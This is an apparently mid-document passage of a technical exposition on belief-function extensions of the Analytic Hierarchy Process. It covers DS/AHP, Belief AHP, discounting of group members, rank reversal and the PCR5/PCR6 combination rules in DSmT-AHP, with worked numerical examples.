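| **Highest belief** | {C}, 0.177 | {C, G}, 0.413 | {C, F, G}, 0.552 | {C, E, F, G}, 0.726 |
| **Highest plausibility** | {C}, 0.543 | {C, E}, 0.833 | {C, E, F}, 0.903 | {C, E, F, G}, 0.969 |

(Beynon prints 0.517 for {C, F, G}, but the masses in the example add up to 0.552.)

Belief and plausibility never decrease as a subset grows, so it makes sense to compare only subsets of equal size. The decision maker therefore has to decide first how many alternatives to keep. If only one is kept, C is the obvious choice. It also has the highest pignistic probability, 0.323, followed by E at 0.205.

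Belief and plausibility lead to different shortlists of two. {C, G} has the higher belief because the person favoured that exact pair on the criterion with the most weight. {C, E} has the higher plausibility because C and E mostly appear in different subsets, so the pair is compatible with nearly all the evidence. This is a good reason to shortlist E instead of G if the person will inspect both options before choosing.

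Nedashkovskaya (2011), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in the Presence of Ignorance Using the DS/AHP Method*, describes a rule that uses both ends of the interval. The degree to which subset *S* is preferable to subset *T* is

[max(0, Pl(*S*) − Bel(*T*)) − max(0, Bel(*S*) − Pl(*T*))] / (sum of the widths of the two intervals)

and *S* ranks above *T* if the result exceeds 0.5. When the intervals overlap, this happens exactly when the midpoint of *S*'s interval is higher. The interval for {C, G} runs from 0.413 to 0.608, and the one for {C, E} from 0.275 to 0.833, so {C, E} wins with a degree of 0.56. The midpoint is an easy tie-breaker, but it gives belief and plausibility equal say, and a cautious buyer may have reason not to.

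### Fewer judgements, and what silence means

Beynon's decision maker made seven judgements about the eight alternatives. Ordinary AHP would need 84, with 28 comparisons on each of the three criteria. The reduction is smaller in small problems. In an example with three cars and four criteria, which Ennaceur takes from Beynon, DS/AHP needs six judgements and ordinary AHP needs twelve.

For the driver in the office, who has driven only cars A and C, the more important gain is that DS/AHP accepts a partial answer. But leaving a car out of every subset lowers its plausibility. Suppose the driver found C more reliable than A and answers that {C} is moderately favourable. With the buyer's weight of 0.6267 for reliability, {C} gets a mass of 0.556 and Θ gets 0.444. The plausibility of B and D falls from 1 to 0.444, although the driver knows nothing about either. If the driver has learned only that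 A is not the best, the accurate answer is {B, C, D}, which lowers only A's plausibility. The method permits this answer, but people may not think to express a liking for C by naming two unfamiliar cars as well, so an analyst should probably ask which alternatives they can rule out as well as which ones they like.

A related problem is that descriptions of DS/AHP differ on what it means to put two alternatives in the same subset. Nedashkovskaya says that all members of a subset are equally favourable. Utkin (2009), in *Multi-criteria decision making with a special type of information*, considers the comparison of a subset with the whole set the main idea of DS/AHP. When such comparisons concern criteria, Utkin takes them to mean that the most important criterion is in the subset but the person does not know which one it is. This reading fits the meaning of a mass. But a person who has studied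 C and F and found them equal will group them, and so will a person who cannot tell them apart. Belief functions can represent the difference between these two cases, but the answers to the DS/AHP questions do not record it.

Listing C and F separately on criterion 2, each with a scale value of 3, does not solve the problem, because it changes the evidence even though the opinion is the same. C and F each receive a mass of 0.169, so their combined mass rises from 0.219 to 0.338. The mass of {E, H} falls from 0.438, which was twice the mass of {C, F}, to 0.338, which equals the combined mass of C and F.

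### What the ignorance figure measures

DS/AHP calculates a level of ignorance at each step, which ordinary AHP cannot do. It uses the criterion's weight, the scale values and the number of subsets, and the decision maker never states how much they know. A change in any of these three inputs can therefore change the level of ignorance even when the decision maker's knowledge stays the same.

The weight has the largest effect on ignorance in Beynon's example. On criterion 1, the person placed six of the eight alternatives in subsets and called one of them extremely favourable, yet the ignorance is 0.571, mostly because the criterion has a low weight. With a weight of 1, the ignorance would be 0.118. A reader who takes 0.571 as a sign of missing knowledge might order more research on a criterion that the person understands well and considers minor.

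The scale values mix strength of preference with strength of evidence. If laboratory tests prove that one car uses one per cent less fuel than the others, the buyer can be certain that it is the most economical, and a mass near 1 would be right. But the buyer's preference for it on this criterion is at most moderate, and a scale value of 2 leaves a third of the mass on Θ even at full weight. So someone with a strong hunch about a large difference would record less ignorance than someone with proof of a small difference.

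For an average scale value *ā*, the formula for Θ simplifies to 1/(1 + *pā*√*d*), so ignorance falls as the number of subsets rises. With a weight of 0.3 and an average scale value of 4, Θ is 0.45 for one subset, 0.37 for two and 0.29 for four. Some decrease is reasonable, since a person who names more subsets has said more. But the square root comes from the zeros in the matrix and has no justification in terms of evidence.

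### Zeros and the missing consistency check

In a pairwise comparison matrix, an entry of 0 ordinarily means that one item is worth nothing compared with another, and 0 has no reciprocal. Ennaceur explains the zeros in DS/AHP as marking subsets that the person did not try to compare, but the eigenvector calculation still uses them as numbers. The person's answers on criterion 2 already imply a value for the missing comparison. If {E, H} rates 6 against Θ and {C, F} rates 3, then {E, H} should rate 2 against {C, F}. The eigenvalue method for incomplete matrices would fill in the same value.

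Filling the gap makes the matrix fully consistent and changes the third numerator from √2 to 1, while the first two stay at 0.9 and 1.8. The masses become 0.243, 0.486 and 0.270. For *d* subsets, filling the gaps always replaces √*d* with 1. Using zeros therefore adds ignorance that the person's answers don't justify whenever there is more than one subset.

Filling the gaps would not provide a consistency check, however, because *d* judgements are only just enough to link *d* + 1 items. Computing Saaty's index with the zeros left in does not help either, because the eigenvalue 1 + √*d* is the same for every set of answers. For two subsets the index is −0.29, which no complete comparison matrix could have. If the person confuses E with F on criterion 2, the calculation will not reveal it. The conflict between criteria cannot replace the check, because an alternative can be good on one criterion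 and bad on another without anybody having made a mistake.

An analyst could check the judgements for consistency by asking a few redundant questions, such as how many times better {E, H} is than {C, F}, and comparing the answers with the implied ratios. This would reduce the saving in judgements, but in Beynon's example even comparing every pair of chosen subsets would add only five questions to the original seven.

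### Choosing the scale

The scale from 2 to 6 limits how much ignorance a person can express. For a single subset on a criterion with full weight, ignorance is a third at the lowest value and a seventh at the highest, so even someone who is completely certain must leave a seventh of the mass uncommitted. On a criterion with a weight of 0.1, a single subset cannot get more than 37.5 per cent of the mass.

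Beynon's *An investigation of the role of scale values* (2002) examines how many values the scale needs and how far apart they should be, and relates both to the level of ignorance on a criterion. It considers both arithmetic and geometric progressions. In the usual arithmetic scale, moving from 2 to 3 raises a subset's mass relative to the other subsets by half, but moving from 5 to 6 raises it by only a fifth. In a geometric scale with the same endpoints and five values, every step raises it by the same proportion, about 32 per cent. Neither progression follows from what people mean by "strongly favourable".

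In Beynon's example, the analyst's choice of scale considerably affects the ignorance figure but not the ranking. Replacing the DS/AHP values with Saaty's for the same words ("moderately" becomes 3, "strongly" 5 and "extremely" 9, with 4 and 7 for the intermediate labels) lowers the final ignorance from 0.091 to 0.056 and raises the discarded conflict from 45 to 55 per cent. C remains the best single alternative, and {C, G} is still the pair with the highest belief.

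Values below 1 cause a more basic problem, because they turn an unfavourable judgement of an option into evidence that it is the best. Dezert and colleagues include a matrix, with no criterion weight applied, in which car A rates only 1/3 against Θ and the pair B and C rates 2. The eigenvector gives A a mass of 0.089, as the formula predicts, and this mass counts as evidence that A is the best car. Beynon's scale avoids this by starting at 2, so a person can only judge against A by favouring the other cars.

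Utkin objects that DS/AHP, like other methods that merge criteria by a chosen formula, is ad hoc and therefore difficult to validate in a given application. The choice of scale and the square root both support this objection, because neither follows from the theory of belief functions, which does not specify how to turn "extremely favourable" into a mass.

### Belief AHP: subsets of criteria

DS/AHP lets people judge subsets of alternatives but still requires them to compare every pair of criteria. Belief AHP lets them judge subsets of criteria too. It dates to *Handling Partial Preferences in the Belief AHP Method*, a 2011 paper that applied it to the life cycle of PVC.

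Ennaceur illustrates grouping criteria with a choice between a Peugeot, a Renault and a Ford on price, style, fuel and reliability. The buyer considers style and fuel equally important and groups them, which leaves three items and reduces the number of comparisons from six to three. Price gets a weight of 0.58, reliability 0.32, and style and fuel together 0.10. Unlike the subsets of alternatives in DS/AHP, the subsets of criteria must together include every criterion, and the buyer compares them with one another instead of with the full set.

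Belief AHP also applies the weights at a different point from DS/AHP. It first derives the masses on each criterion without any weight, then divides each weight by the largest one and keeps that share of the mass. Price keeps all its mass, reliability keeps 55 per cent, and style and fuel, combined beforehand, keep 17 per cent. This method follows the ratios between the weights more closely than DS/AHP does, and the most important criterion loses no mass merely because there are several others.

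The Peugeot wins with a pignistic probability of 0.78. Ennaceur, Elouedi and Lefevre's *Reasoning under Uncertainty in the AHP Method using the Belief Function Theory* presents a later version, which turns the weights into masses on the criteria and treats the judgements about cars as conditional on them. With the same numbers, the Peugeot still wins, but its probability is only 0.57, so the size of its lead depends heavily on how the method brings in the weights. Both results use a printed mass of 0.806 for a judgement of 9, where the eigenvector gives 0.9.

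Ennaceur and colleagues, in *An Extension of the Analytic Hierarchy Process Method*, note that people may struggle to give any degree of preference, even between subsets. They therefore replace the ratio scale with yes-or-no answers and a confidence level, such as 0.8 that comfort matters more than style. In their car example, the Peugeot leads its nearest rival by only 0.386 to 0.375. They present the Peugeot as the most cautious choice, but not necessarily the best.

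### Rank reversal

DS/AHP is not immune to rank reversal. Nedashkovskaya, who reports the first known cases, starts with three alternatives and two criteria with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The person lists each alternative as a subset of its own, with scale values that go beyond the usual 6, and later adds a fourth:

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Belief among three | Belief among four |
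|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 4 | 0.3067 | 0.2215 |
| A2 | 8 | 3 | 0.3143 | 0.2272 |
| A3 | 3 | 7 | 0.3137 | 0.2284 |
| A4 | 5 | 6 | | 0.2653 |

A2 leads A3 by 0.0006 before A4 is added and trails A3 by 0.0012 afterwards. Both margins are far too small to base a decision on. Nedashkovskaya calls A4 irrelevant, which by the paper's definition means that an existing alternative dominates it, but none of them does. A1 and A2 are better than A4 only on the first criterion, and A3 only on the second. A4 is good all round and ranks first, so the example does not show that an alternative nobody would choose can affect the others.

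Such cases do exist, however, as the cause of the reversal shows. Nedashkovskaya attributes it to the constant that rescales the masses after the conflict is removed, but this constant divides all the masses equally and cannot change their order. Let *x* and *y* be an alternative's scale values on the two criteria, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. Under Dempster's rule, its combined mass is proportional to

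*xy* + √*d*(*x* + *y*)

The product is 5.76 and the sum 5.0 for A2, compared with 5.04 and 5.4 for A3. A2 is therefore ahead of A3 as long as √*d* is below 1.8, which holds for three alternatives but not for four. The new alternative's own scale values do not enter the comparison, so even one rated 2 on both criteria, which A1, A2 and A3 all dominate, would cause the same reversal.

For the same reason, the result changes if the person considers the four alternatives two at a time. When *d* is 2, A2 ranks above A3, the reverse of their order in the full ranking. The zeros in the matrix cause this reversal. If the analyst filled the gaps instead of using zeros, √*d* would become 1 and A2 would stay ahead however many alternatives were added.

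A second example has a different cause and a larger effect. Ten textbooks, A to J, are compared on two criteria, and J has a higher belief than C, 0.033 to 0.027. The person then adds a textbook K, which J dominates because K is as good on the first criterion and worse on the second. On the first criterion, the subset {J} becomes {J, K}, so most of the mass that had supported J alone now supports the pair. J's belief falls to 0.012 and C's only to 0.024, so C now ranks above J. If the gaps in the matrices were filled, C would lead J even before K was added, so their order would not change, although J's belief would still fall. Ranking by plausibility would also avoid the reversal, since C leads by 0.228 to about 0.196 both before and after K is added.

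Nedashkovskaya argues that reversals of the first kind are rational when the criteria conflict, and gives the example of a company with two employees. One has excellent analytical ability and poor interpersonal skills, while the other has excellent interpersonal skills and no analytical ability. If both skills are equally important, DS/AHP rates the two employees as equal. The company then hires a third person who is good at both skills, but not as good at either as the employee who excels at it. The new employee becomes the most valuable of the three, which Nedashkovskaya considers desirable.

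The outcome of the hiring story is desirable, but it is not a rank reversal, because the newcomer ranks first on merit and the first two employees remain tied. Nothing in the story justifies A2 and A3 changing places, still less a poor fourth alternative having the same effect as a good one. Nedashkovskaya also accepts that reversals are permissible when resources are fixed but not when they can be added or removed. Even with fixed resources, a reversal would have to be justified by the new alternative's effect on the value of the old ones, but the formula depends only on the number of subsets.

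## Weighting decision makers in DS/AHP by discounting

When several people use DS/AHP, each produces a set of masses on the alternatives. Dempster's rule can combine these sets as it combines criteria, but it weights them all equally. Beynon's 2005 method weights members differently. Each member first works through the whole hierarchy alone. The analyst then sets a discount rate for each member, with higher rates for less important members, and moves that share of the member's mass to ignorance. Finally, Dempster's rule combines the adjusted masses into the group's result.

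Beynon illustrated the method with a small real decision, the choice of textbooks for a university course, and later recalled that the judgements came from fellow academics. The case suits DS/AHP because lecturers can leave out any book they have never opened. There is no way to check which textbook was best, so the example shows how the procedure works but is not evidence that unequal weights improved the choice.

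### What discounting does to a person's masses

The discounting operation comes from Shafer's 1976 book. If α is the retention factor, the share of mass that a person keeps, then

*m*_α(*S*) = α*m*(*S*) for every set *S* other than Θ

*m*_α(Θ) = α*m*(Θ) + (1 − α)

Bishop Hooper's witness is a simple case, with a mass of 1 on A and an α of 0.6.

Suppose the office decides that the driver should count for less than the mechanic, and gives the driver a retention factor of 0.5 and the mechanic a factor of 1. The driver's masses were 0.3 on {C}, 0.3 on {A, C} and 0.4 on Θ. They become 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. The mechanic still has 0.3 on {A}, 0.5 on {A, B} and 0.2 on Θ. Dempster's rule now gives these results:

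| Set | Driver at full weight | Driver discounted by half |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.474 | 0.375 |
| {A, B} | 0.263 | 0.398 |
| {C} | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| {A, C} | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Θ | 0.105 | 0.159 |

Car C loses support because only the driver favoured it. Car A also loses some, because the driver's mass on {A, C} counted against B and, combined with the mechanic's mass on {A, B}, supported A alone. Discounting the driver weakens both effects, so B's pignistic probability rises from 0.167 to 0.252 and A's falls from 0.680 to 0.644. Discounting a member can therefore raise the probability of a car that member knew nothing about.

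Discounting never changes the order in which a person ranks single alternatives, because it multiplies every belief by α, turns a plausibility of *q* into 1 − α(1 − *q*), and mixes the pignistic probabilities with equal shares, all of which preserve the order. It also reduces the conflict between two members by multiplying the mass on the empty set by the product of their retention factors, which here lowers it from 0.24 to 0.12.

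### From importance weights to retention factors

The absolute size of a retention factor matters, since a person's evidence counts in full at 1 and not at all at 0. With importance weights, usually only the ratios matter. If a group decides that one member should count twice as much as another, it could use factors of 1/3 and 2/3, which sum to one, or 1/2 and 1, which leave the more important member's evidence undiscounted. The two pairs are equivalent in ordinary AHP, but in DS/AHP they can produce different winners.

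Suppose that member 1 puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, member 2 puts 0.35 on A and 0.65 on B, and member 2 counts double. With factors of 1/3 and 2/3, member 1 has 0.300 on A, 0.033 on B and 0.667 on Θ, and member 2 has 0.233, 0.433 and 0.333. With 1/2 and 1, member 1 has 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, and member 2's masses don't change. Combining each pair gives:

| Retention factors | A | B | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
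| 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.378 | 0.365 | 0.258 |
| 1/2 and 1 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0 |

A little algebra shows where the order changes. Before rescaling, A's combined mass exceeds B's by

0.8α₁ − 0.3α₂ − 0.25α₁α₂

The 0.8 is member 1's margin in favour of A, and the 0.3 is member 2's margin in favour of B. Without the last term, only the ratio of the factors would affect the winner. With α₁ at half of α₂, the expression equals α₂(0.1 − 0.125α₂), so A wins if member 2 keeps less than 0.8 of their mass and B wins if they keep more. When the factors are small, each member's masses combine mostly with the other's ignorance, and the result resembles a weighted sum. As the factors grow, the masses combine mostly with each other, and the result comes to resemble a product. Ordinary AHP would choose A here with either scaling, by 0.533 to 0.467 if the group merges the members' priorities arithmetically and by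 0.579 to 0.421 if geometrically.

Making the factors sum to one has the strange effect that a group whose members agree becomes less certain as it grows. If *n* equally important members are all certain that A is best, each keeps 1/*n* of their mass, and the combined ignorance is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ. This is 0.25 for two members, 0.30 for three and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches 0.37 as *n* increases.

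Dividing all the weights by the largest one avoids this, since equally important members are then not discounted. But each member's factor now depends on the largest weight in the group, so a member with no opinion can change which alternative wins. Suppose a third member joins the two above, counts three times as much as member 1, and knows nothing about either alternative. The factors are then 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The third member's mass is all on Θ, so it has no effect on the combination, and A wins by 0.378 to 0.365. Without the third member, the factors are 1/2 and 1, and B wins. An irrelevant alternative can change the outcome in a similar way in ordinary AHP.

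A group could avoid both problems by setting each retention factor directly. If every other member has all their mass on Θ, the group's result is the remaining member's discounted masses. The group can therefore set each member's factor by asking how much of that person's evidence it would accept if nobody else had anything to add. The answer is on an absolute scale, and it is much closer to a judgement of reliability than of rank, which matters for the dispute described below.

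Two other ways of weighting masses look simpler. A weighted average of the members' masses depends only on the ratio of the weights. Dezert and Tacnet, in *Evidential Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Analysis based on DSmT-AHP*, object that a source that knows nothing still changes the average. If a wholly ignorant driver has a quarter of the weight, averaging moves a quarter of the mechanic's mass to Θ. Dempster's rule avoids this only if the driver's weight doesn't reduce the mechanic's retention factor. If the factors must sum to one, the mechanic's factor is 0.75 and the same quarter of the mass moves to Θ.

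The other option is to enter an important member's masses several times, which is how Saaty explains weights in ordinary AHP. Smarandache and colleagues tried this first but gave it up because repeatedly combining a source with itself soon produces almost total conflict. In the example above, entering member 2's masses twice raises the conflict from 0.62 to 0.85. Factors of 0.791 and 0.209 would require a thousand copies in all. Repeating a member's masses also treats one person's opinion as several independent pieces of evidence, the same mistake as counting a shared magazine review twice.

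### Criterion weights and personal weights

DS/AHP already has a way of reducing the influence of unimportant criteria, and it is much gentler than discounting a person. On Beynon's criterion 2, the decision maker gave two subsets scale values of 3 and 6, and the criterion's weight of 0.3 left 0.343 on Θ. At a weight of 1, the masses would have been 0.288, 0.576 and 0.136. Suppose a person holds those full-weight masses and has a retention factor of 0.3. The masses become 0.086, 0.173 and 0.741, so the ignorance is more than twice as high as when the criterion's weight was 0.3. The difference persists at other values:

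| Value | Ignorance if it is the criterion's weight | Ignorance if it is the person's retention factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Dividing a subset's mass at weight *p* by its mass at full weight gives the share that it keeps:

*p*(Σ*a* + √*d*) / (*p*Σ*a* + √*d*)

A criterion weight in DS/AHP is therefore a form of Shafer's discounting, with this share as the retention factor. When *p* is below 1, the share is always larger than *p* and grows with the scale values. A weight of 0.3 gives a retention factor of 0.76 for the subsets at 3 and 6, and 0.56 for a single subset rated 2. Someone who states strong preferences on a minor criterion loses a smaller proportion of their mass than someone who states mild ones, whereas a personal discount reduces both by the same proportion.

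In ordinary AHP, a group that merges priorities arithmetically can treat its members as one more layer of the hierarchy, and a weight of 0.3 has the same effect in every layer. In DS/AHP, a weight of 0.3 reduces a group member's influence far more than it reduces a criterion's. Belief AHP is more uniform because it applies a plain retention factor to the criteria too. Belief function theory gives no reason to prefer either treatment, but an analyst who uses both in one calculation should at least tell the group that the two kinds of weight are not comparable.

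The stage at which the analyst discounts also matters. As Dezert and colleagues describe it, Beynon's method discounts each member's overall result, after combining the criteria. Suppose a member puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on Θ for each of two criteria. The combined mass on A is 0.84, and a retention factor of 0.5 reduces it to 0.42. If the analyst discounted each criterion first, the two masses of 0.3 on A would combine to 0.51. With ten such criteria, discounting at the end would leave 0.50 on A, while discounting at the start would leave 0.97 and so hardly reduce the member's influence.

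Discounting at the end therefore prevents anyone from contributing more than α of belief to any subset of the alternatives, however many criteria there are. Its drawback is that the mechanic gets the same factor for reliability and for style. An office that wanted both this limit and separate factors could reduce the mechanic's masses on style for lack of expertise, combine the criteria, and then apply an overall factor. It would have to consider the number of criteria when choosing the separate factors.

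### Alliances and majorities within the group

Beynon (2006), in *The Role of the DS/AHP in Identifying Inter-Group Alliances and Majority Rule*, clusters group members to show who agreed with whom. Weighting the members and combining everyone at once doesn't show this. Beynon's method measures the distance between each pair of members' masses, joins the closest members first, and continues until everyone belongs to one cluster. A dendrogram (tree diagram) records the order in which members joined and the distance at each merger. Members who join early form an alliance, and a cluster that contains more than half of the group can supply a majority decision.

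A suitable distance has to take account of how sets overlap. Someone who puts everything on {A} disagrees less with someone who puts everything on {A, B} than with someone who puts everything on {C}. One common measure starts from δ(*S*), the difference between two people's masses on a set *S*. It multiplies the differences for every two sets *S* and *T*, weights each product by the number of alternatives the sets share divided by the number in either, and adds up the results:

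distance = √(½ × sum of δ(*S*)δ(*T*)|*S* ∩ *T*|/|*S* ∪ *T*|)

The distance between the people who chose {A} and {C} is 1, and the distance between those who chose {A} and {A, B} is 0.71.

Beynon (2004), in *The DS/AHP Method of MCDM under Ignorance*, had already presented this way of ordering the members in a hypothetical example and described it as building a consensus. The conference paper also plots how much ignorance each member left and how unspecific their judgements were, meaning the size of the sets they gave mass to. An organiser can use such a plot to distinguish people who disagree from people who have said very little.

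The order in which members join does not affect the final masses, because Dempster's rule gives the same result in any order. Smarandache and colleagues note that most other combination rules lack this property. The order does affect the intermediate results, which show how the group's position changes as each person or cluster joins. It also matters if the group stops at a majority, because the remaining members' evidence is then left out entirely, which is much harsher than applying a low retention factor. Stopping there may be acceptable when the judgements are preferences and the group has agreed to majority rule, but it is risky when they concern facts.

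Single linkage, the clustering technique that Beynon uses, defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. It therefore tends to join dissimilar members through a chain of intermediate ones. Suppose five people put 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 on car A and the rest on car B. Each is 0.15 away from the next, so all five join at a distance of 0.15, although the people at the two ends are 0.60 apart. The dendrogram therefore doesn't separate the three who favour A from the two who favour B.

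Discounting can also interfere with clustering. If one person is certain of A and another is certain of C, their distance is 1. Discounting with a retention factor of 0.1 for each reduces that distance to 0.1, and the method may identify them as allies because the group considers both unimportant. The analyst should therefore measure distances before discounting. Even then, two people who leave nearly all their mass on Θ will be close together, and the method may group them only because they share ignorance. A majority of people may also hold a minority of the importance weight, so a group that has assigned weights must decide whether a majority means most of the people or most of the weight.

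### Treating importance as reliability

Dezert and colleagues object that Beynon's group method uses importance weights as if they were reliability factors. They call this "disputable" because importance can rest on politics or rank, and low rank is no reason to move a person's mass to ignorance.

The problem is clearest when nobody disagrees. At the President's table, for example, the President might have no view on a technical question, while a scientist puts 0.9 on one option and 0.1 on Θ, which represents ignorance. If the group has given the scientist a retention factor of 0.3 purely because of rank, the result is 0.27 on the option and 0.73 on Θ. If low importance means that the scientist should give way to more important people, the scientist's finding should stand here, because none of them holds a different view. The method instead records mostly ignorance about a question the scientist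 understands well.

The same confusion affects the group's final ignorance figure. In the scaling example, neither member left any mass on Θ, so the combined ignorance of 0.258 came entirely from the weighting factors of 1/3 and 2/3. In a full DS/AHP calculation, low criterion weights also create ignorance, which makes the final figure an even poorer measure of what the members do not know.

According to Dezert and colleagues, anyone who uses Dempster's rule must treat importance and reliability as the same thing, because their own method of discounting for importance does not affect the rule's result. This limitation applies only to using that method with Dempster's rule, and does not rule out other approaches within Dempster-Shafer theory. In *Combining sources of evidence with reliability and importance for decision making*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues propose an importance discounting method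 for use with the theory, because sources can differ in importance as well as in reliability.

The best defence of Beynon's method is that importance and reliability may coincide when a group weights its members by expertise. Beynon bases the discount rate on members' "perceived individual levels of importance", a phrase that does not specify why a member is seen as important. If a department gives a lecturer more say because that lecturer has taught the course and knows which books students can follow, a colleague's lower weight does reflect doubt about the colleague's judgement. It is then right to move some of the colleague's mass to ignorance. Smarandache and colleagues accept that a designer may treat importance and reliability alike, though they think it generally better to separate them.

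The reply also gives the retention factor a meaning that a group can check against a track record. Suppose the mechanic has correctly named the most reliable of four cars in 16 of 20 past cases. The retention factor should be below 0.8, because a mechanic who guessed would still be right a quarter of the time. If the retention factor α is the chance that the mechanic's judgement is sound, and the mechanic otherwise guesses at random, then α + (1 − α)/4 = 0.8 and α is 0.73, a value that cannot be calculated from the ratios between the members' weights.

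Even a discount for expertise can count the same weakness twice. The driver who has driven only two of the four cars, and answers accordingly, has already left mass on Θ. Reducing the driver's remaining mass for knowing few cars would penalise an honest answer. The discount should cover only doubt that the driver's masses don't already reflect, such as habitual overconfidence about the cars the driver knows.

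This defence fails when a weight reflects authority or a personal stake. In that case, the office could set the retention factors by expertise alone, combine the masses, and let the manager choose from the shortlist that the evidence supports.

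## DSmT-AHP: a separate treatment of importance and conflict

Dezert and colleagues designed DSmT-AHP so that a group could give a member little weight without turning that member's evidence into ignorance. Their method replaces Dempster's rule, which DS/AHP uses, with PCR5, which keeps the conflicting mass. It also moves the mass taken from an unimportant source to the empty set instead of Θ.

Both changes come from Dezert-Smarandache theory (DSmT), an extension of belief functions that has been under development since 2002. It allows more than one answer to be true at once. For example, if Mary and Paul are suspects in a crime, they may have committed it together. Someone buying one car has no such overlap, so DSmT-AHP uses ordinary subsets of the alternatives.

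### Returning the conflict to the sets that caused it

PCR5 begins as Dempster's rule does, by multiplying masses and assigning each product to the intersection of the two sets. The rules differ when the sets have no alternative in common. Suppose one person puts 0.6 on A and another puts 0.3 on B. Their product, 0.18, is conflict. PCR5 divides it between A and B in the ratio of the masses that produced it, 0.6 to 0.3, so A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.06. For two sources and any non-empty set *S*,

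*m*(*S*) = (sum of products whose intersection is *S*) + (sum, over every *X* that shares nothing with *S*, of *m*₁(*S*)²*m*₂(*X*)/(*m*₁(*S*) + *m*₂(*X*)) + *m*₂(*S*)²*m*₁(*X*)/(*m*₂(*S*) + *m*₁(*X*)))

The masses already sum to one, so there is nothing to rescale.

Combining the mechanic's and the driver's judgements gave two conflicting products, 0.09 between {A} and {C} and 0.15 between {A, B} and {C}. PCR5 splits the first equally and gives 0.094 of the second to {A, B} and 0.056 to {C}. The combined mass on {C} is then 0.161, twice what it was under Dempster's rule, because C was involved in all of the conflict. Car A still has the highest pignistic probability, at 0.609, but C, at 0.218, overtakes B, at 0.174, which was second under Dempster's rule. In Zadeh's example, PCR5 divides nearly all the mass equally between meningitis and concussion and leaves 0.0003 on the tumour.

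### Three or more sources

Suppose a third person puts 0.1 on B. The product of the masses 0.6 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.1 on B is 0.018. PCR5 multiplies the two masses on B to get 0.03, then divides this conflict in the ratio 0.6 to 0.03, so A gets 0.01714 and B gets 0.00086. Adding a second supporter of B reduces its share of the conflict from a third to less than 5 per cent.

PCR6 adds the two masses on B instead of multiplying them. The ratio becomes 0.6 to 0.4, so A gets 0.0108 and B gets 0.0072. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that the two rules differ only when the same set appears more than once in a conflicting product, which cannot happen with two sources.

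Dezert, Dezert and Smarandache (2021), in *Improvement of Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules of Combination of Basic Belief Assignments*, give a clearer case with four sources, each certain of its answer. Two choose {A, B}, one chooses B and one chooses C. PCR5 gives each answer a third of the mass, while PCR6 gives {A, B} a half and the other two a quarter each. Three of the four sources rule out C, so giving C a third of the mass is hard to justify. Martin and Osswald, who proposed PCR6, also call it more intuitive in *A new generalization of the proportional conflict redistribution rule* (2008). In their tests on random masses, the choice of rule sometimes changed the decision, but they could not say whether the difference was significant.

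Under either rule, the order of combination affects the result. Suppose the manager is certain of car A, and the mechanic and the driver are each certain of car B:

| Procedure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| PCR5, manager and mechanic first, then driver | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| PCR5, mechanic and driver first, then manager | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| PCR5, all three at once | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| PCR6, all three at once | 0.333 | 0.667 |

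In the first row, the manager and the mechanic are combined first and get 0.5 each, so the driver's full unit of mass then outweighs the manager's remaining 0.5. A convenor could therefore influence the outcome by deciding who joins last. Smarandache and colleagues advise combining all the sources at once, which prevents this. For a group of three or more, PCR6 is the better choice because PCR5 gives B no more mass when it has two supporters than when it has one.

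### Discounting towards the empty set

*Importance discounting* multiplies all of a source's masses by an importance factor β, between 0 and 1, and puts the remainder on the empty set:

*m*_β(*S*) = β*m*(*S*) for every non-empty set *S*

*m*_β(∅) = β*m*(∅) + (1 − β)

In DSmT-AHP, mass on the empty set represents only how much importance the source has lost, although in other uses of belief functions it can represent conflict or an answer missing from the list. The masses on the other sets, including Θ, keep their ratios to one another, whereas Shafer's discounting increases the share on Θ.

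The analyst then combines the sources with an extended PCR5 that treats the empty set like any other set. Because the empty set shares no elements with the other sets, it conflicts with all of them and receives a share of each conflicting product that involves it. Finally, the analyst deletes the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest to sum to one.

Dempster's rule cannot be used for this purpose, because it ignores importance discounting altogether. Let *c*(*S*) be the sum of the products that intersect in a non-empty set *S* before discounting. With factors β₁ and β₂, both above zero, each of these products becomes β₁β₂ times as large. Products that involve the empty set contribute only to the empty set. Dempster's rule divides by the total on the non-empty sets, so the combined mass is

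β₁β₂*c*(*S*) / (β₁β₂ × sum of *c* over all non-empty sets) = *c*(*S*) / (sum of *c* over all non-empty sets)

The factors cancel, and the result is the same as without discounting. The argument works for any number of sources.

Smarandache and colleagues illustrate the new operation with two sources. The first puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and the second puts 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B. With factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the first source has 0.16 on A, 0.04 on B and 0.80 on the empty set, and the second has 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20. The table compares the results with those of reliability discounting at the same values:

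| Procedure | A | B | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR5, no discounting | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0 |
| PCR5, importance factors 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0 |
| PCR5, reliability factors 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.370 | 0.470 | 0.160 |
| Dempster's rule, with or without importance discounting | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0 |

(They print 0.64 and 0.36 in the first case, but their formula gives the figures above.)

The second source prefers B, and most of B's gain comes from the mass that the first source assigns to the empty set. Combining the second source's 0.48 on B with the first source's 0.80 on the empty set returns 0.48² × 0.80/1.28 = 0.144 to B, nearly two thirds of B's total before rescaling.

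Importance and reliability discounting favour the same alternative here by similar margins. Dividing the ignorance of 0.160 from reliability discounting equally between the two alternatives gives 0.450 and 0.550. The main difference is that importance discounting leaves no ignorance, which is right because neither source expressed any.

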